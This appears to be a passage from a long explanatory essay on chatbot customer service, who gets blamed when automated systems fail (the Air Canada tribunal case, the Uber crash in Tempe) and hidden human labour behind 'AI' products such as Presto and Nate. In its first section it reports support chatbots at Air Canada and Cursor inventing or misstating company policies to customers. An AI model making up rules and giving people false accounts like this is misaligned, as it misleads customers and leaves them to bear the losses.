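### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known dispute over a chatbot's advice began on 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

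Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. (All amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars.) Moffatt bought full-price tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November, before flying home. After months of emails, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023. An Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon.

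Moffatt easily reached a human representative, who read the complaint and agreed that the chatbot was wrong. The airline still would not pay, so Moffatt had no recourse within the company.

Moffatt took the case, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), records that the airline argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The well-known claim that Air Canada blamed its own chatbot therefore comes from Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument, not from a quotation of it.

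Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. He treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it made a misleading statement, that it was careless in doing so, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that he suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada objected that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also cited its contract terms but did not supply a copy.

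The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and the $125 Moffatt had paid in fees. It seems to have made two $10 errors in adding up the fares. Its itemised figures give damages of $670.88, but few people would return to a tribunal to recover the missing $20.

The award came 15 months after the chat. Excluding the refunded fees, Moffatt gained $687, nearly all of it money that the airline should never have kept. Whether a similar case is worth bringing depends on the time it takes and the chance of losing. Suppose a claim takes ten hours, which the customer values at $25 each, and has a 70% chance of success. If the claim fails, the customer also loses a $125 filing fee. The time is worth $250 and the expected loss from the fee is $37.50, so the claim is worth filing only if it is for more than about $410, which is far more than Pollick lost.

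A company has much less at stake in each case. If 100 customers had claims like Moffatt's and only five sued and won, the airline would pay about $4,000 instead of $65,000. Bad publicity may well cost more than the award, but most small claims never make the news.

Moffatt's chat took place almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The wrong answer may have come from an outdated script. Language models can also make up rules. In April 2025, Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, was logging some customers out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to support and got a reply from "Sam", a bot, which said the cause was a new policy of one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. Some customers cancelled before Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, publicly corrected the answer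 and apologised.

Moffatt could in principle have found the real policy by clicking on a link, but Cursor's customers had no real policy to check, and the invented one explained the fault so well that they had little reason to doubt it. They got a correction within days because they complained together in public, which is hard to do about a private billing error.

### The agents who take the hard calls

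When bots take the simple questions, human agents spend more of their day on difficult ones. *Contact Complexity in Customer Service* (2024) compared 200 contacts that software had scored as very simple with 200 scored as very complex. The customer's problem was resolved in 85% of the simple contacts but only 26% of the complex ones, and 62% of the complex ones were transferred at least once.

In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 30 simple contacts of five minutes each and ten complex ones of 15 minutes each in a day. A bot then takes over all the simple contacts, and the company cuts staff to match. The agent still works for five hours but now handles 20 complex contacts. At the resolution rates above, the share of contacts the agent resolves drops from 70% to 26%, and the average contact takes twice as long. The agent is as good as before but looks much worse on both measures. Managers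 who keep the old targets will press staff to rush the customers who need the most time.

Companies can monitor support workers closely. Taobao's are remote gig workers who handle three chats at once on average. They are paid per chat, with a bonus that depends on quality, and activity logs record when they click, type or look up an order. Companies could also use these logs to assess workers more fairly, for example by comparing them only on chats of similar difficulty.

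The Taobao experiment also shows how a bot's failures affect the person who takes over. When the AI agent handed over a problem it could not solve, the chat took 19% longer than a comparable one handled entirely by a human, but customers were about as satisfied. When software escalated a chat because the customer was frustrated, the chat took 41% longer than a comparable human one and was rated 0.93 points lower. Workers in these chats also sent fewer messages than in other escalated chats and did less to find information or offer solutions.

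Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats could no longer be saved. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, they put in more effort and the ratings fell by less. A customer who wastes time with a bot can therefore also get less effort from the worker who takes over, who may already expect to fail.

Automation did help staff with the rest of their work. Workers with the AI agent paid more attention to the chats they handled alone, and customers rated those chats slightly higher. But fewer than one chat in ten was eligible for the AI agent, and the workers kept their jobs. A company that uses the time saved to cut staff shouldn't expect the same benefit.

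AI tools that assist agents also have uneven effects. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes another experiment at Alibaba, which compared five groups of agents. With AI help, three groups replied faster, one showed no clear change, and the fifth replied about 9% more slowly. More of the fifth group's customers also came back within ten minutes.

It is less clear whether agents face more abuse. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, which makes support bots. More than half admitted trying to get round a chatbot. Some shouted "human" and others swore. People may use up their anger on the bot, or they may be angrier by the time an agent answers. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Doctorow (2026) half-seriously describes a "perverse moral case" for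 having software absorb the shouting, though he would prefer companies to fix the problems.

UJET's *The Agent and AI Disconnect* (2026) found that 71% of 250 American agents were thinking of leaving their jobs. This is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because the figure doesn't show how many wanted to leave before AI arrived, and UJET sells contact-centre software. The Communications Workers of America, a union, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that companies use AI to "de-skill and speed up work". A company can de-skill the work even when calls get harder, by making agents follow a script.

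### Deliberate obstruction or bad measurement

Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of technology companies, believes much of this obstruction is deliberate. He argues that most large companies use customer service to wage "wars of attrition" against their customers, with endless queues, menus that lead nowhere and staff who have no power to help. In his view, this saves money only where customers can't easily leave, since a company with real competitors would lose them.

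Researchers call such needless friction "sludge". Cass Sunstein's book *Sludge* (2021) covers the forms, queues and procedures that come between people and what they want, some of which nobody designed as obstacles. In 2019, the marketing researchers Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu offered a model closer to Doctorow's argument. In it, a company can profit from making complaints tiresome because customers with smaller claims give up before reaching anyone who can authorise a refund. The model explains why obstruction can be profitable, but it does not show how many companies do it on purpose.

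The rival explanation is that companies want to cut costs and measure the results badly. Entrepreneur argues that companies trap customers in loops when they reward bots for deflecting people instead of solving problems. This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a team tests two versions of a help page and keeps the one with higher containment. The version with the less visible button for reaching a person may well win, and after a dozen such tests the button could be almost impossible to find.

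The cases above fit this explanation somewhat better. The Commonwealth Bank misjudged its call volumes and ended up paying overtime, which would be an unlikely result of a successful plan to wear customers down. Klarna's chief executive blamed too much attention to cost, although he was unlikely to admit to deliberate obstruction. The loop that trapped Pollick looks like a fault, because a company trying to hide its staff would probably not offer a staff member four times. Doctorow also overstates his case when he writes that nobody has ever been pleased to find a chatbot, since half of Gartner's respondents found service easier with AI.

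Air Canada's conduct fits his argument better. By February 2023 the airline knew that its chatbot had misled a customer, Moffatt, but it chose to leave the loss with Moffatt and contested the claim for another year. That isn't evidence that it designed the chatbot to mislead.

Comparing how well a company's bot handles sales and refunds could help distinguish the two explanations. The company saves money when a customer abandons a refund claim, but may lose a sale when a customer abandons a product question. If the bot handles sales well and refunds poorly, and the two tasks are about equally difficult, deliberate obstruction becomes more likely. Internal records would be better evidence, especially if they showed managers rejecting a change because it lowered containment, even though it solved more problems.

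Intent also matters less once a company knows what is happening. A company that has never checked why 250 customers left may be careless. If it surveys them, learns that the bot didn't help, and still counts them as savings, it is knowingly profiting from their wasted time. That probably satisfies the knowledge condition in Benjamin Ferguson's account of exploitation.

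## Why blame falls on the person nearest the failure

A support worker who takes over a chat from a failing bot may get a low rating for a conversation that the bot had already spoiled. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, so that the system still looks sound.

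Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers, managers, regulators and software share control of an automated system.
2. A human operator stays formally in charge of it.
3. When the system fails, observers look for a human cause and find the operator first.
4. The operator therefore takes the blame for a failure that he or she could not have prevented.

The claim that control is shared is the easiest of these to support. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. The stall warning also misled the crew, because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded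 again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Most workplace accidents have several causes, though, so shared control alone does not show that the operator had too little control.

American aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Many automated services, such as Waymo's driverless cars, have nobody in this role, and blame may fall on outsiders instead. Elish suggests that this happened between 2015 and 2017, when other drivers repeatedly rear-ended Google's test cars. The drivers took the blame, but the cars may have been moving in ways that people did not expect.

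The claim about observers has mixed support. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a newspaper blamed "Human Error" in a front-page headline, although the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank. But when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that those accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and that the technicians had no way to detect the fault. If she is right, operators are most likely to be blamed after sudden, public accidents in which they were visibly at the controls.

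The conclusion is too strong. Elish herself usually writes of "limited control", and the Air France pilots had enough height and information to recover at first. A more defensible conclusion is that operators get a much larger share of the blame than they had of the control. Nobody can measure those shares exactly, but this version fits more of the cases, including the best-known one.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

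On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was behind the wheel.

Vasquez's job was to watch both the road and the software, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet and take over in an emergency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. That night the car prompted her to take control only once in 39 minutes, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

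The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account of the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

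The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the driver took over. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only make the crash less severe. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

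Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic brakes during tests, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators in each car to one. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars, and told Wired that cost was not a factor. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Even so, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, urged executives and lawyers by email to put the second operator back.

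Vasquez looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds, while her phone streamed a television show. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. Either way, the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

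The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. It does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

In deciding who was to blame, the police and prosecutors focused on Vasquez. In the days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would "likely not be at fault" but did not rule out charges against the driver. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why. She also thought the video of the collision was probably misleading and asked for an expert to establish what the driver should have been able to see.

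Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

At the sentencing hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. People do this job badly, and the NTSB cites decades of research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that seldom fails. The more reliable the system, the worse people become at noticing its mistakes. On the website Visual Expert, a commentator argues that the agency contradicted this research by concluding that Vasquez caused the crash.

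The two findings are compatible, because a driver can be careless and her employer can still be wrong to rely on drivers never being careless. Streaming a show for the whole trip is worse than letting one's mind wander, but some lapses were predictable across hundreds of drivers, and only Uber could make them less dangerous. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had restored the second operator, left Volvo's automatic braking on and installed cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds. In a simulation, its newer software braked more than four seconds before impact. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but nobody who decided on braking, staffing and supervision was criminally charged.

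### A crumple zone, a gap or a sink

Two other ideas are often confused with the moral crumple zone. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators could foresee or control, so nobody may meet those conditions. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies described "accountability sinks", arrangements in which an organisation hands a decision to a rule or system so that the people affected can't reach anyone able to change it.

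Suppose a shop assistant scans a jar of coffee labelled $4, and the till charges $9. She can see the mistake, but she can't override the price.

If the customer shouts at the worker, or her manager marks her down for the complaint, she is a moral crumple zone, meaning that she is blamed for somebody else's failure because she is the person closest to it.

If the pricing software had learned to ignore certain discounts, and neither the shop nor the supplier could have predicted it, there would be a responsibility gap: nobody would be to blame, including the shop assistant. Such gaps are probably rare in shops. Even if nobody could predict the particular error, somebody chose to use software that makes unpredictable errors and to give the staff no way to correct them. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Accepting that argument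 would have created a gap even though the company was plainly in charge.

The till is an accountability sink if head office removed the override and sends complaints to a form that generates only automatic replies. A manager made that decision and could reverse it, but neither the customer nor the assistant can find out which manager it was.

These problems can occur together, and a sink often produces a crumple zone, because an angry customer who can't reach head office can only complain to the assistant. But they need different remedies. If the manager stopped penalising the assistant for the till's mistakes, that would help her, but the customer would still be $5 short. Letting the assistant override the till would fix both problems. With a true gap, somebody would have to agree to cover losses that were nobody's fault.

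### How people divide blame in experiments

Famous accidents can't show how people usually assign blame, so researchers have used invented accidents to test this. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors in a November 2026 experiment. Each juror read two of four stories in which an AI system caused accidental harm. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her online videos and used it to stage a fake kidnapping. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that provided it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again.

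In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the blame. When they had to reassign that blame, they often shifted it to the victim or the user, and not only to the company. They did so in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method.

The range is wide because a shift is hard to define. Suppose a juror gives the AI 20% of the fault, the company 40%, and the user and the victim 20% each. If she removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises to 25%, although her opinion of the victim hasn't changed.

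Small shifts in blame can still cost victims a lot of money. If a victim with a $100,000 injury goes from 0% to 5% of the fault, most American states would cut the award to about $95,000, but under the rule of contributory negligence the victim would get nothing.

These results support part of Elish's argument. Blame that people would like to put on a machine can end up on individuals, including the person who was harmed. But the jurors did not have the option of blaming an employee supervising the AI, so the experiment does not show that blame moves to workers. The jurors also decided alone on a screen, without lawyers or discussion.

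Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people blame machines less than humans. Awad and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. People may also judge companies more harshly than Elish's argument implies, since a study found that real jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

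*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a test of whether blame depends on who performs the harmful act. In one scenario, an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to do it by hacking banks. In another, the roles were reversed. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. This suggests that people put more blame on whoever is closer to the harm, but the hacker also chose the crime. A shop assistant who reads out the till's price did not choose it, so she may get more sympathy than the hacker did.

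### Blaming Kevin

People can also shift blame onto the software. Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles and list them as staff. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported research suggesting that people readily blame these "employees" for mistakes at work. One manager in the study described an agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, colleagues would say that "Kevin made a mistake", according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*.

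In one experiment from the research, managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents. Some thought an AI team member called Alex-3 had written them, while others thought an unnamed AI tool had. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by the consulting firm whose researchers helped to run the study, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

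That summary omits an important qualification in MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, which found no statistically significant difference overall across 813 usable responses. The effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI employees. These managers checked the work 16% less intensively and were 44% more likely to pass it to someone else for review. The finding is plausible, but an effect confined to one subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Other features of those organisations may also explain why their managers reacted differently.

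If the result holds, it is compatible with Elish's argument, because different people assigned the blame in each case. After the crash in Tempe, outsiders judged the human nearest to the failure. In the office experiment, the nearest human was the manager who should have caught the error, and that manager was also the one assigning blame. People in that position have an obvious reason to blame Kevin.

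Blaming software also works poorly when the consequences are serious, because nobody can fine it or put it on probation. Emma Wiles, the lead researcher, told reporters that "every agent is owned by a person" and that this person will be held responsible. A manager who is used to blaming Kevin may therefore check less carefully and still take the blame for a serious mistake.

### What a human check needs

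Human checks still catch errors, so none of this means that companies should remove people from automated systems. Even the managers who found 18% fewer mistakes still found most of those their colleagues did. In Uber's tests, drivers regularly took over when the software went wrong. A rough calculation shows how much a second safeguard can help. Suppose a driver who looks away a third of the time misses a third of emergencies, and automatic brakes miss three in 20, as in Volvo's simulations. The driver alone would miss about 33 emergencies in 100, but the driver and brakes together would miss only five if they fail independently.

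Human review works only if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority. An alert 0.2 seconds before a crash does not leave enough time. At Three Mile Island, instrument readings led the operators to believe that there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The employee at Andon Market who could not sell two mugs lacked the authority to do so.

Finally, employers must not penalise reviewers for overruling the software. If a shop counts every price correction as a loss and ranks its assistants by the total, the assistants will soon stop making corrections. A target for cases per hour is a less obvious penalty. Disagreeing with the software slows reviewers down, since approving a case takes one click and rejecting it may require an explanation.

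The Tempe crash suggests that the work must also keep people alert. Vasquez had the authority to brake, a clear view and enough time, but she had spent hours watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene. After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a break after two. Andon Labs had an easier task when it reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, because a single unusual case was bound to hold people's attention.

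In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise the algorithms governments use. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because promising human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff, who become a moral crumple zone.

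Green studied governments, but companies have similar reasons to like a check that exists mainly on paper. It costs little, reassures customers and provides someone to blame. Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the organisation. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case.

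Businesses could gather that kind of evidence fairly cheaply. A retailer could plant 100 wrong prices in its tills and count how many the assistants correct, how long each correction takes and whether anyone gets into trouble for making one. If they correct 90, the human check is worth having. If they correct five, the retailer should find out whether the assistants missed the other errors or noticed them but had no power to act, because more training would help only if they missed them.

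## How hidden labour and customer harm are documented

Few companies publish tests of how well their human checks work. To find out how much human labour an automated service uses, or what happens when it fails, outsiders mostly rely on records made for other purposes, such as share prospectuses, or on what workers and customers will tell them.

### Company filings and Presto Automation

Companies that sell shares to the American public must file reports on their business and may not mislead investors in them. Such filings exposed one of the best-documented cases of hidden labour in a live service. The Californian company Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* lists Carl's Jr. and Del Taco among the company's clients and quotes its August 2023 claim that the system took more than 95% of orders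 "without any human intervention".

*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how Presto's ordering system worked. When a driver ordered food, software turned the speech into text and showed it to a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and software read the confirmation aloud to the driver. The first version of Presto's own technology, which it began installing in September 2022, could not complete any order without a worker. In June 2023 Presto began testing a better version at a few restaurants, where workers still entered about 70% of orders.

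Presto could claim such high rates because it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If a worker in the Philippines typed in the order and nobody at the restaurant had to help, Presto recorded a "non-intervention". The table shows how much this definition affected its rates in late 2023.

| Who counts as a human | Restaurants using Presto's own technology | Orders completed without human help |
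|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff only | All | 85% on average |
| Anyone | The few testing the better version | Less than 30% |
| Anyone | Most of the others | None |

Some executives knew the figures were misleading. In January 2023 one of them objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto had also described technology from another company, Hi Auto, as its own. Restaurants belonging to Presto's largest customer kept using Hi Auto's system. The table leaves out those restaurants because Presto did not know in detail how much human help the system needed.

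Presto disclosed its reliance on human workers in stages, after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 the company acknowledged that it used off-site workers, and in November it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed them. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the restaurants testing the better version, and that workers handled every order at most of the others. The 70% figure in headlines therefore made Presto look more automated than it was.

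In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but did not fine it, after considering its finances and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then it had left the stock exchange and deregistered its shares, so it no longer had to file reports. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reported that a venture capital group had bought its assets and invested $18 million. The business, now private and called Presto Phoenix, kept Presto Voice and its customers. The public can no longer use its filings to check how many orders human workers enter.

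### Nate and the fraud charges

Private companies disclose much less, so hidden labour may come to light only if investigators obtain their internal records. Nate, founded in about 2018, sold an app that it said could complete a purchase on any shopping website with one tap. When a customer buying trainers pressed "buy", AI would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the order.

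According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the share of purchases that Nate's AI completed was "effectively zero". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand while Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. Saniger allegedly restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed Nate's automation rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret.

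Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The case was still undecided in June 2026, when *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described it as the first of its kind heading for trial rather than settlement. The court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November.

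*Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, by the law firm White & Case, contrasts these criminal charges with the mild outcome in January for Presto, whose case had similar facts. ("AI washing" means exaggerating a product's use of AI.) The firm attributes the difference to prosecutors' growing confidence in AI cases. The allegations against Saniger also include active concealment, whereas Presto corrected its filings once it knew of the investigation.

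Waymo also called its intervention rate a trade secret when Senator Markey asked for it. It may have a good reason, since rivals could learn something from the rate. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company is protecting a real trade secret or hiding an embarrassing figure, and they would not have learned about Nate's dashboard if investigators had accepted a trade-secret claim.

### What investor protection leaves out

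The law Presto broke forbids raising money from investors through false or misleading statements of "material" facts, meaning ones a reasonable investor would consider important. Presto's order takers mattered to the case because its reliance on them showed that the technology was worse than advertised. The SEC cited a stock analyst who had not known how many orders people took and would have considered it when rating the shares. The SEC did not report what the workers earned or how long their shifts were, because the case did not depend on either.

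If Presto had told investors from the start that people abroad were paid $1 an hour to enter every order, it would not have misled them about its technology, but the workers would still have earned $1 an hour. In the Nate case, the acting US attorney listed investors, honest startups that lose funding, and the progress of AI as harmed, but not the contractors in the Philippines.

Other workers can also have an interest in knowing whether a service is automated. The sociologist Antonio Casilli argues that fast-food chains used the threat of AI to discourage Californian staff from demanding higher wages. If a drive-through's "AI" is a worker abroad, those staff bargain with a false impression of how easily software could replace them. Securities law gives them no claim unless they also bought shares.

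Casilli, Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville distinguish between workers who train AI, workers who verify its output, and workers who imitate it when it fails. Presto's order takers mostly imitated it. Casilli also claims that up to 70% of automated fast-food orders "fail", but this misreads the figure, which counts orders that a person entered. The customers may well have received what they ordered.

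### Leaks and the Builder.ai story

Journalists can often expose hidden labour sooner than regulators if someone inside the company gives them documents or describes the work. An anonymous source supplied the best-known figure about Just Walk Out. A news article cast doubt on Nate's use of AI in June 2022, almost three years before the charges. Saniger allegedly still continued to claim that people handled only payment risks, training and unusual purchases. Readers usually cannot check such leaks because publishing the documents might identify the source. The source may also know only one part of the business.

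Some stories that look like leaks have no inside source. Builder.ai, a London company once worth $1.5 billion, offered to build apps with help from an AI called Natasha. When it went bankrupt in 2025, news sites reported that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer then shared the claim with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn.

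In *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, Gergely Orosz (2025) corrected the story on 12 June, a week after repeating it in his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. Former employees told him that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator using the language models GPT and Claude. Builder.ai also hired between 500 and 1,000 developers through outsourcing companies in India, Vietnam, Romania, Poland and elsewhere to build apps for its customers. Orosz thinks the "700 engineers" figure probably came from a garbled account of these developers.

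He also explains why the original story was implausible. An engineer pretending to be a chatbot would take 10 to 30 minutes to write the code for each reply, and customers would notice. To answer in time, the engineer would need an AI program to write the code, and then the company might as well connect customers directly to that program.

This argument is convincing for a chat window but less so for a finished app, which customers expect to take weeks. Orosz's sources also feared that the story would damage their careers, so they had a reason to emphasise the real technology. However, Builder.ai had not hidden its developers. Its 2021 advertising promised customers an app built by Natasha and a "network of geeks". It is unclear how much of each finished app the AI wrote, so Builder.ai may still have exaggerated the AI's role.

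An accusation about money brought the company down. It had estimated its 2024 revenue at $220 million and then cut the figure to about $55 million, according to the Financial Times, and its lenders seized its remaining funds. The false story was easy to believe because cases like Presto's are real.

### Asking the workers

Interviews can reveal what filings leave out, including pay, unpaid hours and whether people like the job. For 'Ghostcrafting AI', Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months over three periods studying Bangladeshis who find work on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. They interviewed 34 people for 45 to 60 minutes each, wrote short biographies of three workers, and watched about 60 hours of classes at training centres in Dhaka and Jashore.

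"Ghostcrafting AI" is a term for the improvised work people do to keep AI systems running without getting credit for it. In the study that introduced the term, six participants said that clients had pressed them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and eight had faced threats of legal action for showing finished work in their portfolios. Freelancers who cannot show past work have trouble winning better jobs, so hiding their work directly reduces their earnings.

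Twelve participants described penalties or bans from automated systems that gave no adequate explanation. One man was testing whether a chatbot could detect offensive language, and the platform flagged his account when he uploaded his test files, which contained offensive phrases. Another estimated that clients offer Bangladeshis $10 for a job worth $50. A third worked through a friend's American profile and earned far more for similar work.

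Abdullah, one of the three workers in the biographies, has rented a desk at a training centre for three years because he has no computer. He also works part-time at a fuel station for about $90 a month. Habib, who began in internet cafés, now runs a training centre and hopes his children will consider the same career if it interests them. One transcriber had automated her own job by getting captions from YouTube and tidying them up before sending them to clients, who may well think they are paying for human typing. This takes her half an hour at most instead of two or three hours.

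Fieldwork like this is good at showing how workers experience and get round the rules, but 34 people are too few to show how common each problem is. Twenty-eight of the participants were men. Rahman and Sultana recruited partly through training centres, and Habib says most people drop out within the first few years, so the sample may miss many of those for whom the work went worst. Only 15 of the 34 labelled data for AI. Many of the others designed graphics or websites, and although their treatment matters, it is weak evidence about the labour behind AI.

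Journalists can cover more countries by interviewing people remotely. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 in depth. Most of their examples concern Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, where people write questions for language models and grade the answers.

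John, a PhD student in Brighton, England, earned $15 an hour, but in three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. His real rate was about $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage. Workers in Portugal, the United States and Germany estimated their real pay at about $4, less than $5, and $7 an hour. Some said they earned nothing for a task if they ran out of time. An earlier study of platform workers in poorer countries found that 34% of their working time was unpaid, so John's experience does not seem unusual.

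One worker told a researcher quoted in the article that, despite all the difficulties, "I know that I'm free". Many valued the flexible hours, especially those who cared for children or relatives, though none of the workers Bird and Schepers interviewed considered the job a career. Outlier replied to the accusations without answering the specific questions. Its general manager said that tens of thousands of people had earned a total of hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, but readers cannot judge whether the pay was fair without knowing how many hours they worked.

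The interviewees were not a random sample, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. But Outlier forbids contractors to discuss their work, so some who were badly treated may have stayed silent. The strongest evidence comes from documents rather than interviewees' memories. Some of Outlier's British job adverts offered less than the minimum wage, and AlgorithmWatch obtained an internal document naming Google as a client.

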